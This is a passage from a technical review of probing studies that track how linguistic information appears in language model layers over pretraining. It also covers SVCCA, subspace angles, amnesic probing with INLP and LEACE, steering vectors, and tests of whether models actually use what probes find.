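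Onset times alone can't show whether a probe relies on more than the words. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained a probe on three of the four sentence types in the third row and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy rose from 55% at step 0 to about 82% by step 9,000, compared with about 60% for word counts. So within the first 19 billion tokens of training, a probe could use context to recover information about a sentence's moral meaning.

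For the first task, accuracy reached 94% at step 4,000 and barely changed afterwards. To look for later changes, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test vectors and measured how much was needed to bring the probe below 60% accuracy. The amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of this drop came from the scale of the vectors rather than from a more fragile representation, because the same noise has more effect on smaller vectors. With each layer's vectors rescaled to a common size, the amount stayed between 13.8 and 15.0. Codelength, which can also show changes after accuracy stops rising, levelled off in the smaller Pythia models at about the same time as the probing scores.

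## Following layers and checkpoints together

Most of the learning curves in the previous section have one score per checkpoint. The score comes either from a single layer, as in the ALBERT study, or from a learned mixture of layers, as in the large RoBERTa study. Either kind of score can be misleading if the most informative layer changes during training. The grid below uses invented numbers to show the accuracy of separate probes for one property at three layers and three checkpoints.

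| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | **90** | 82 | 70 |
| Layer 2 | 75 | **90** | 80 |
| Layer 3 | 60 | 76 | **90** |

A probe on a mixture of layers can rely on layer 1 at the early checkpoint and on layer 3 at the late one, so its accuracy stays near 90%. The accuracy of a probe on layer 1 alone falls by 20 points, which looks like forgetting, although the property is as readable at the end as at the start. If the model had lost the information, accuracy would fall at every layer. A study of the late checkpoint alone would place the property at layer 3 and miss its earlier peak at layer 1.

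Probing every layer at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained 2,610 probes with one mixture of layers per checkpoint, and separate probes for all 13 layers would have required 33,930. Probing every layer at only a few checkpoints and looking for changes in the best layer takes less compute.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a mild case of this problem. They studied how well Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word in different phrases, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each layer, they measured the distance between the word's vectors in the two phrases and calculated how much of the variation in human ratings of relatedness these distances explained. In the 14-million-parameter model, layer 3 explained the most variation at the end of training, but the amount it explained dipped between steps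 5,000 and 50,000. Using the best layer at each checkpoint gave a somewhat smoother curve, so part of the dip was specific to layer 3. The two curves were still very similar, with a correlation of 0.96.

The best-layer curve tends to be too high because each point is the highest of several noisy scores. Choosing the layer on development data and reporting its score on test data avoids this bias.

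### When only the last layer declines

Gjinika, Arici and colleagues (2024) report a larger difference between layers in *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*. They tracked compression, the score based on description length, across the checkpoints of Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Four of their five tasks involve judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For example, "Chad slows the cart" is correct and "Chad disappears the cart" is not. The fifth involves judging whether a sentence is humorous.

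In the two smaller models, compression at the last layer fell for four of the five tasks after about 150 to 180 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, compression at the other layers stayed steady, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the whole model was losing grammatical information. The middle layers generally had the best compression.

Accuracy alone would not have shown most of these differences. On one grammatical task, the layers of the fully trained 160-million-parameter model had nearly identical accuracies, averaging about 97.5%, but their compression ranged from 2.1 to 10.

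Gjinika and colleagues suggest that the last layer specializes in restoring masked words, but Pythia models are trained to predict the next token. Specialization alone also doesn't explain why the last layer of the largest model did not decline. The difference between model sizes is consistent with an effect that Van der Wal and colleagues call saturation, in which small models' vectors have too few dimensions for the output layer's word predictions and performance can drop late in training. They saw benchmark scores fall between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model size except 410 million parameters. The decline Gjinika and colleagues found began within that range, around steps 72,000 to 86,000, but neither study tested whether saturation caused it.

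The humor results are harder to interpret because the humorous sentences are jokes and puns, while the others come from news headlines and Wikipedia. A probe could tell them apart by style, which may be why compression was high throughout the network.

### Correlating representations with SVCCA

A layer's vectors can change a great deal while probing accuracy stays the same. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures the similarity of two sets of vectors directly:

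1. Run the same text through two networks, or two checkpoints of one network, and collect a vector for each token from each.
2. Within each set, keep only the directions that account for 99% of the variation.
3. Find one direction in each set such that the tokens' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. Repeat this for further pairs of directions.
4. Average the correlations.

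With ρᵢ for the correlation of the i-th pair, and m₁ and m₂ for the sizes of the two layers, the similarity is

ρ̄ = (1 / min(m₁, m₂)) Σᵢ ρᵢ.

*SVCCA* (2017) compared every layer of image classifiers at every point in training with every layer of the finished network. This produces a layer-by-checkpoint grid of similarity scores without using labeled data. The method searches for matching directions, so two layers can score highly even if they store the same information in different directions.

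Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, applied the method to a two-layer LSTM language model that they trained for 50 epochs on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. SVCCA alone does not show what two representations have in common, so they also trained taggers, smaller LSTMs that predicted the next word's tag rather than the word itself. The tags gave the word's part of speech, semantic category or topic, with topic defined as which of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from. After each epoch, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model's layers with the corresponding layers of the finished taggers.

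Two baselines help interpret the scores. A second language model with different initial weights reached a similarity of only about 0.64 to the first, so 0.64 is a more realistic ceiling than 1. Taggers trained on shuffled tags gave a floor, because any similarity between them and the language model must come from the shared text.

In the LSTM layers, the language model was most similar to the part-of-speech tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilize. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns part of speech first and topic later, as it begins to use more distant context.

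The evidence about topic is weak. The language model was always less similar to the real topic tagger than to the one trained on shuffled topics, and the real tagger was only 36% accurate. In the MultiBERTs, by contrast, topic was among the first properties a linear probe could read. The two studies used different topic labels, architectures and measures. A probe needs only a few useful directions, while SVCCA averages over many, so a property that takes up little of the vector can be easy to probe but barely affect the similarity.

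Saphra and Lopez also trained ordinary probes on each checkpoint. The results stayed fairly flat while the model's predictions kept improving, so they concluded that such probes are ineffective for studying training. The results may also have been flat because the first trained checkpoint came too late to capture an early rise. It came after 227 million tokens, whereas the steepest gains in the MultiBERTs were over by step 10,000, which Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count as about 133 million tokens.

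### Task subspaces in the MultiBERTs

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used the trained probe itself to describe the representation. Their nine tasks were part of speech, dependencies, semantic tags, named entities, coreference, topic, sentiment, question answering, and natural language inference.

A linear probe for c labels is a matrix of c directions in the model's 768-dimensional space. Only the part of a token's vector that lies in the subspace these directions span affects the prediction. A part-of-speech probe with 51 tags therefore uses at most 51 of the 768 dimensions. The researchers trained their probes with the variational code, which favours probes that use as few dimensions as possible.

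To compare two subspaces, A and B, they find a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 for each, Q_A and Q_B, and compute

M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B,

angleᵢ = arccos(σᵢ),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of M, which measure how closely the best-matching directions align. If each subspace has just one direction, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then M is 0.6 and the angle is 53°. Making all of a probe's weights ten times larger would not change the angle. Unlike SVCCA, this method doesn't need the same text for both sides, so it can also compare tasks with different datasets.

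The scores, angles and layers changed as follows:

| Training steps | Probing scores | Angle between successive checkpoints | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | Little improvement | Large over the first 100 steps, then smaller | Drops into the lower half of the model |
| 1,000–10,000 | Steepest gains | Around 45° | Rises |
| 10,000–500,000 | Slower gains on some tasks | Decreases | Separates by task, then stabilizes |
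| 500,000–2 million | Small gains | 5–20° by the end | Mostly stable |

For part of speech, the codelength kept falling and the probe's directions kept changing after the F1 score levelled off, so the representation was still changing in ways that the F1 score did not reflect.

The layers where information about each task was concentrated also kept shifting. Syntactic tasks and the simpler semantic ones settled in the middle layers, while topic moved lower and sentiment and inference moved higher. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the tasks share layers for much of training and that the task order Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT emerges quite late. An undertrained model could therefore show a different order from a fully trained one.

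This conclusion relies on mixing weights, which can be distorted if BERT's layers produce vectors of different lengths at earlier checkpoints. Training a separate probe on each layer at a few checkpoints would test whether the best layers really shift.

The angles also can't be compared directly, because the intervals between checkpoints vary. The 45° angles mostly cover 1,000 steps each, while the later official checkpoints are about 71,000 steps apart on average. The rate at which the directions turned per step therefore fell much more than the angles suggest. Some of the remaining angle may also come from the probes, since two probes trained on the same checkpoint need not find the same directions. Training each probe twice on the same checkpoint would show how much of the angle comes from this variation.

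#### Which labels improve late

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also broke the scores down by label. Determiners, pronouns, times and numbers stopped improving after about 10,000 steps, while nouns and the names of people and organizations kept improving. Nouns and names are open categories, and the researchers suggest that the model gets better at them as it encounters more names. The late gains on named entities may therefore reflect growing knowledge of names more than an ability to recognize entities that emerges late. Relations between clauses also improved until about step 100,000.

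#### Overlap between tasks

The subspaces for part of speech and dependencies were close together throughout training. The named-entity subspace overlapped more with part of speech and semantic tags than with dependencies. These patterns were present even in the untrained model, so some of the overlap must come from the words and labels. The overlap grew between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weakened as the tasks separated. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that training a model on related tasks might work best when the overlap is greatest, but they did not test this.

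In tests of fine-tuning from five checkpoints, starting at step 20,000 (1% of pretraining) brought most tasks within 5% to 10% of their best score, but starting at step 5,000 was not enough. For most tasks, the gains from fine-tuning appeared at roughly the same point in pretraining as the gains in probing scores.

### Speech models with different training targets

De Heer Kloots and colleagues, in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, measured every layer at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, each with 12 transformer layers. There were two seeds for each of three training targets:

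- Wav2Vec2 learns to pick the correct representation of a masked piece of audio from several wrong ones.
- First-round HuBERT learns to predict which cluster of acoustic features a masked piece belongs to.
- Second-round HuBERT does the same, but its clusters come from layer 6 of the first-round model.

They tested nine levels of structure, from acoustics to parse trees. They mostly measured how the vectors were arranged, rather than classification accuracy. For example, they measured how well phones (individual speech sounds) formed separate clusters. They chose these measures partly because Saphra and Lopez had found that classifiers were insensitive to changes during training. For parse trees, they used Hewitt and Manning's structural probe.

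In Wav2Vec2 and first-round HuBERT, information about acoustics, phones and syllables peaked one after another in the earlier layers, and most information about words and syntax peaked together in layer 7. The models learned in a similar order during training, with acoustics first, then phones, syllables and words, and syntax last. In second-round HuBERT, information about phones, syllables and word forms peaked near the top, in higher layers than meaning and syntax, and the learning curves were closer together.

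The two rounds of HuBERT have the same architecture and training audio. The difference therefore comes from their prediction targets, which the comparison of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA could not isolate. The second round does benefit indirectly from the first round's training, because that training produced its targets.

The peak layers emerged between steps 10,000 and 50,000 and then barely moved, so following one fixed layer across checkpoints would be fairly safe after step 50,000. When training was doubled to 200,000 steps, only the parse trees improved consistently.

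Syntax comes late here but early in many text models. A text model receives words or word pieces as input, whereas a speech model must first find the units in a continuous signal. De Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest that syntax may depend on recognizing words first, or that the models may take longer to combine information across long stretches of speech. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppressing word information during training would be one way to test the first.

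### Differences between pretraining seeds

Researchers can check whether a second language model would develop the same way by comparing training runs. The extended Pythia suite has ten runs per model size, and the MultiBERTs include 25 finished models, five of which have intermediate checkpoints.

The angles of more than 80° between probes from different MultiBERTs seeds are close to what chance would give, since two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually within about 4° of perpendicular. The centers of gravity were similar, however, so different runs can represent a task at a similar depth but in almost unrelated directions. Their representations may still have something in common. Using SVCCA, which matches directions between two networks before comparing them, Saphra and Lopez found a similarity of up to 0.64 between their two LSTMs.

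Initial weights seem to matter more than small differences in data. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained extra models on a similar corpus, and the angles between these and the official models with the same initial weights were only around 60°. In the Pythia runs, each seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so comparing the runs does not separate the two effects.

Van der Wal and colleagues report that small Pythia models predict the learning curves of larger ones well. Averaged over pairs of model sizes, the correlation was 0.99 for probing scores and 0.94 for subspace angles. These correlations combine all tasks and checkpoints, so they are high partly because some tasks are harder than others at every size and most scores rise during training. They do not establish that each change happens at exactly the same step across model sizes.

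Timing can also be more consistent than location. Rivière and Trott repeated their analysis on nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and looked for the head that attended most from an ambiguous word to the word that clarified it. In every run, this head's attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the others, so an average location of 3.5 would not describe any of the models.

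Researchers should find the best layer and the time of the main change in each run before comparing runs. If accuracy jumps from 50% to 90% at step 1,000 in one run and at step 2,000 in another, the average curve shows two smaller jumps, although each run had only one. The sample size is the number of pretraining runs, so five models with six probe seeds each provide five independent results rather than thirty.

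### Abrupt learning of syntax

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, argue that BERT acquires part of its syntax in a sudden jump. They trained BERT-base with three seeds and measured how well its attention heads followed grammatical relations. For each relation, they chose the head that most often linked the right pair of words, then calculated the percentage of words linked correctly. They also tested the model's grammar with BLiMP.

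Training loss dropped sharply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three runs. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues infer that grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern.

To test this, they added a term to the training loss,

L = L_word + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where L_word is the usual loss for predicting masked words, and γ measures the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words. A positive λ discourages this attention, and a negative λ encourages it. The results after 100,000 steps were:

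| Attention to grammatical relations | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Discouraging the attention pattern throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy and removed the sudden improvement, which supports the claim that the model needs the pattern, or something closely related to it, to learn grammar normally. But encouraging the pattern did not improve accuracy, and the attention score did not correlate with the models' abilities across the 25 finished MultiBERTs. The model may need only a certain amount of this attention and gain nothing from more.

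These onsets come later than the steepest gains in the MultiBERTs probes, which ended around step 10,000, even though both studies trained BERT-base with a similar recipe. The measures differ in that a probe can learn to label a word's grammatical relation from weak or scattered evidence in the word's vector, whereas the attention score requires a single head to pick out the other word in the relation. A probe may therefore be able to read some syntactic information well before attention heads specialize in syntax.

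#### What checkpoint spacing can hide

Chen and colleagues define the time of a breakthrough as the step where a curve bends upward most sharply:

break(f, Δ) = arg max over t of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

Here f(t) is the score at step t, and Δ is a chosen number of steps. If no checkpoint exists at t + Δ or t − Δ, they estimate the score there from the available checkpoints. The formula always returns a step, even for a smooth curve. For the scores 50, 52, 56, 64 and 70, it picks the third checkpoint, although nothing sudden happens there, so the size of the bend matters as well as its location.

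Wide spacing can also make different curves look the same, as in this invented example:

| Step | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual improvement | 50 | 57.5 | 65 | 72.5 | 80 |
| Sudden improvement | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The official MultiBERTs release has no checkpoints between steps 20,000 and 40,000, so the two runs would look identical. If the attention pattern and the grammatical ability both emerged within that interval, a researcher also could not tell which came first.

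Chen and colleagues found the same breaks with continuous scores, so the breaks are not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. They acknowledge that the breaks might disappear with a different architecture or optimizer. The three runs used different seeds but the same settings, so they cannot rule this out.

The same limit on timing applies to the Pythia results of Rivière and Trott, who report marked shifts at steps 1,000 and 2,000. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000. The data can show that the models improved within these intervals, but not whether this took ten steps or several hundred.

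## Checking whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can read information that the model never uses, and most studies do not test for this. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models and found that only 19% used methods that intervene on the model. Of 147 studies with probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. The probes' success varied little between grammatical phenomena, although the models' own performance clearly varied.

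A researcher can test whether information at a given layer matters by removing it, changing it, or comparing the probe's results with the model's outputs.

### Removing what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT-base's vectors and measured how well the model still predicted words. If w is a direction of length 1 that a probe relies on, the vector h without that direction is

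h′ = h − (w · h) w.

For h = (5, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), w · h is 3, so h′ is (3.2, −2.4). The product w · h′ is 0 for every word, so a probe that uses only w can no longer tell words apart.

A new probe can usually find the property in other directions, so the researchers used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project out all the directions it uses.
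3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until its accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure its word predictions.

Any large change to the vectors could harm prediction, so one control removes the same number of random directions. Another adds the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrains the later part of the model. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. The second control is easier to pass because adding labels raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when the vectors are unaltered.

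The results below are for BERT's final vectors, with the word to predict visible in the input. With nothing removed from these vectors, the model predicts about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 11.44% | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
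| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.22% | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.76% | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 86.09% | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.25% | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 58.51% | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% |

A probe finds the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than chance, yet removing this information does not hurt BERT's word prediction. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. Removing dependency information took out 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random directions instead hurt word prediction nearly as much.

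Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the points lost after removal (rank correlation −0.09, p = 0.87). (Elazar and colleagues print the correlation's size as 8.5, apparently a percentage.) But raw accuracy is a poor measure here, because guessing the most common label scores 86% on named entities. Using each probe's gain over guessing instead gives a correlation of 0.77 from the same table. Six properties are too few to establish either figure, and the properties whose removal lost the most points also had the most directions removed. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read.

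An average over all words also hides large differences between parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word masked, as in BERT's training. After they removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. The model often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

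### The effect of removal at each layer

To test an earlier layer, the researchers removed a property from that layer and ran the remaining layers as usual. They compared how much this worsened word prediction with how much removing random directions did.

When the word was hidden, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. A probe could predict the tags accurately only toward the last layers, so relying on the probe alone would have meant missing the importance of layer 3. Removing named entities did the most harm at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries did the most harm at layers 5 to 7.

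When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech or named-entity information lowered prediction accuracy most at layer 11, by 41 and 31 points respectively. Yet a probe could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer. The late effect also contrasts with the order Tenney and colleagues reported, in which part of speech comes early. But predicting a visible word is close to copying it, and a model may need different information for that than for filling a gap. In some layers, removal improved the predictions.

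Later layers can also restore what the researcher removes. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn. When the model could see the word, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, probably because the model could work out the tag again from the word's identity. When the word was hidden, removal at layer 2 left later probes at 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above guessing. A small effect at an early layer may therefore mean that the model recovered the information rather than that it didn't need it.

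### When removal damages other information

INLP can remove much more than its target. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment on BERT's final vectors with INLP and two methods that change the vectors less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also uses the labels to find the directions, and has been proven to remove all linear information about the property.

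Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. The original accuracy was 94.12%.

| Method | Dependency relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

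With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the ones INLP found in two of the three tests, so the original finding for the 45 tags did not replicate. INLP depends on random starting values, and this time it removed 765 directions instead of 585. The gentler methods removed only 45 directions and still reduced the accuracy of a probe for the tags to about 16%, close to guessing.

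The gentler methods support the conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but they give smaller estimates of the effect. Removing dependencies lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 under INLP. These results come from single runs. All the layer-by-layer results above rely on INLP, so they need repeating with one of the gentler methods.

The random control is also weak because it changes the vectors much less than the real removal does. In the hidden-word version, the vectors' average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.81 after mean projection for dependencies and 0.97 after random removal, where 1 means no change in direction. The real removal may therefore look more specific than it is. A fairer control would match the size of the change as well as the number of directions.

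All these methods leave nonlinear information in place. They also remove anything else that correlates with the labels, such as a word's position in the sentence.

### Steering with a probed direction

Instead of removing a property, a researcher can push a vector toward a different value of it. Li and Subramani did this for inflection, which their probes could read in every layer. For each category i, such as plural or past tense, they computed a steering vector,

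s(i) = μ(i) − λ · (average of μ(j) over all other categories j),

where μ(i) is the average vector of words in category i and λ sets how strongly the other categories count. They added these vectors to the representations of 1,000 test words and measured how the predictions of an MLP probe changed.

In most models, the average change in the probe's probabilities and the share of predictions that flipped were both above 0.95 in every layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, both fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 about a tenth of the way through the layers, then recovered. Li and Subramani attribute the dip to layers in which a single direction accounts for most of the variation among vectors. But GPT-2 and Pythia also have such layers and show no comparable dip, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

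The experiment does not test whether the models use inflection, because it measures another probe's predictions. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not measure the models' output. A vector built from the averages of labelled groups will tend to change the predictions of a classifier trained on the same labels, whether or not the models use inflection.

Another problem is that the larger values of λ, which went up to 100, would make steering vectors for different categories point in nearly the same direction. Suppose past-tense words average (10, 1) and all other words average (10, −1). With λ = 1, the steering vector is (0, 2), which changes only the number that differs between the groups. With λ = 100, it is (−990, 101), which mostly changes the number they share, as the vectors for other categories would too.

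#### Measuring the model's own predictions

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tests whether BERT uses information about relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater", because the verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT's vector for the gap wrongly encoded the verb as inside the clause, the model should favour "are" over "is".

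The researchers used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, so that the directions would not pick up singular and plural forms. They then built two versions of the vector for the gap,

h(inside) = h₀ + α Σ |w · h| w,

h(outside) = h₀ − α Σ |w · h| w,

where h₀ is the vector without the eight directions, the sum runs over those directions, and α, set to 4, controls the strength. They inserted each version at one layer, ran the rest of the model, and measured the probability of the wrong verb as a share of the total for "is" and "are".

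Probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer of the BERT models, but only the interventions in the middle layers changed the choice of verb as English grammar predicts. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, which suggests that the model represents clause boundaries in a fairly general way.

Even if pushing a vector along w changes the output as expected, the model may not normally rely on that direction. For example, a later unit might respond only when the value along w exceeds 5, while real text produces values between −1 and 1. Adding 10 would then change the output by activating a unit that real text never activates. Keeping the altered values within the range found in real text reduces this risk. Removing w is another check, because in this example it would leave the output unchanged.

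### Comparing probes with the model's choices

A less invasive test checks whether probe results agree with what the model does. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained parse-tree probes on 32 models, from small ELECTRA models to Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, the test of grammatical preferences used earlier on RoBERTa checkpoints. Scores from Hewitt and Manning's structural probe explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

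The structural probe predicted accuracy on one of the 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. But a control probe trained to recover distances between static word vectors predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a probe can show one such correlation without capturing syntax.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked, case by case, whether the model preferred the correct sentence when the probe found the crucial grammatical link, and failed to when the probe missed it. On three of four difficult test sets, the two results disagreed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Some disagreement is expected even between accurate tests. If the probe is right on 80% of sentences and the model on 70%, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 38%. Still, the observed rates give no sign that the probe found what the model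 relied on.

#### Grammaticality and probability

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that probes did better than the model's own probabilities. They took 50,000 ordinary English sentences and made a damaged copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a linear probe to separate the two sets using the vector of the last token, and tested it on human-curated judgments in six base models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. The middle layers generally worked best.

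The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than the average log probability per token did. Log probability was better at separating plausible from implausible sentences when all of them were grammatical. The English probe also transferred to other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, the table gives the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores above a random unacceptable one, so guessing scores 0.50.

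| Language | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The probe's advantage over sentence probability depends on which sentences are compared. When the Dutch test paired each sentence with a near-identical ungrammatical one, picking the more probable sentence was correct 86% of the time, and using the probe was correct 84% of the time. Pairing removes most differences in vocabulary and meaning, which otherwise affect a sentence's probability.

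Across the English tests, the rank correlation between probe scores and sentence probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47. The models therefore contain a signal of grammaticality that a probe can read and that differs from sentence probability. Wang and colleagues did not alter that signal, so their results do not show whether it influences the models' next-word predictions.

#### Probing and prompting

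Prompting means asking the model for an answer directly. *When Models Know More Than They Say* compares prompting with probing on analogies. In one task, the model ranks passages from Augustine's Latin sermons by how closely they parallel a given passage in style and structure. In the other, it ranks short stories by whether they illustrate the same proverb as a given story. The score is mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every correct match ranks above every wrong one.

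| Method | Sermons | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Prompt, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompt, GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The paper interprets the gap on sermons as knowledge that the small model has but cannot reach through instructions. The gap could have a simpler explanation, because parallel passages tend to be close together in the text. Ranking passages only by distance scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The prompts listed 20 candidates in random order to hide this cue, so the probe and the prompted model were not given the same task.

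The equal scores on stories are also weak evidence that the two methods agree. In pairwise comparisons, the prompted Llama model ranked a true match above a false one 49% of the time, which is about chance. It may have failed to follow the scoring instructions, regardless of what its vectors contained.

### Testing use across layers and checkpoints

To show that a model uses a property, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, a study needs to measure a behaviour that should depend on it, such as the choice between "is" and "are". At each layer, the researcher can remove the property with mean projection or LEACE, run the remaining layers, and compare the damage to the behaviour with the damage from a random change of similar size. Training a new probe on each later layer shows whether the model has restored the property. The researcher can also check for wider damage by testing the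 model's predictions of words that should not depend on the property. The next step is to shift the property's value in both directions, within its normal range, and test whether the behaviour changes as grammar predicts.

A plot of the probe's score at each layer should also show the effect of removing the information the probe finds, because the two can peak at different layers. A test that prompts the model or compares its probabilities should use the same examples as the probe and give the model no extra cues.

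Across checkpoints, the researcher must find the directions again each time, because they rotate during training. The model's overall ability also changes, so equal losses in points can mean different things. One way to adjust is to calculate

U = (A_random − A_removed) / (A − A_chance),

where A is the model's normal accuracy, A_random and A_removed are its accuracies after the two kinds of removal, and A_chance is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose guessing scores 50%. At an early checkpoint, accuracy is 60%, falling to 59% after random removal and 54% after real removal. At a late one, the figures are 90%, 88% and 68%. The extra loss grows from 5 to 20 points, but U is 0.5 both times. At checkpoints where the model still performs near chance, U is unstable and removal has almost nothing to damage, so a missing effect there is not evidence that the model ignores the property.
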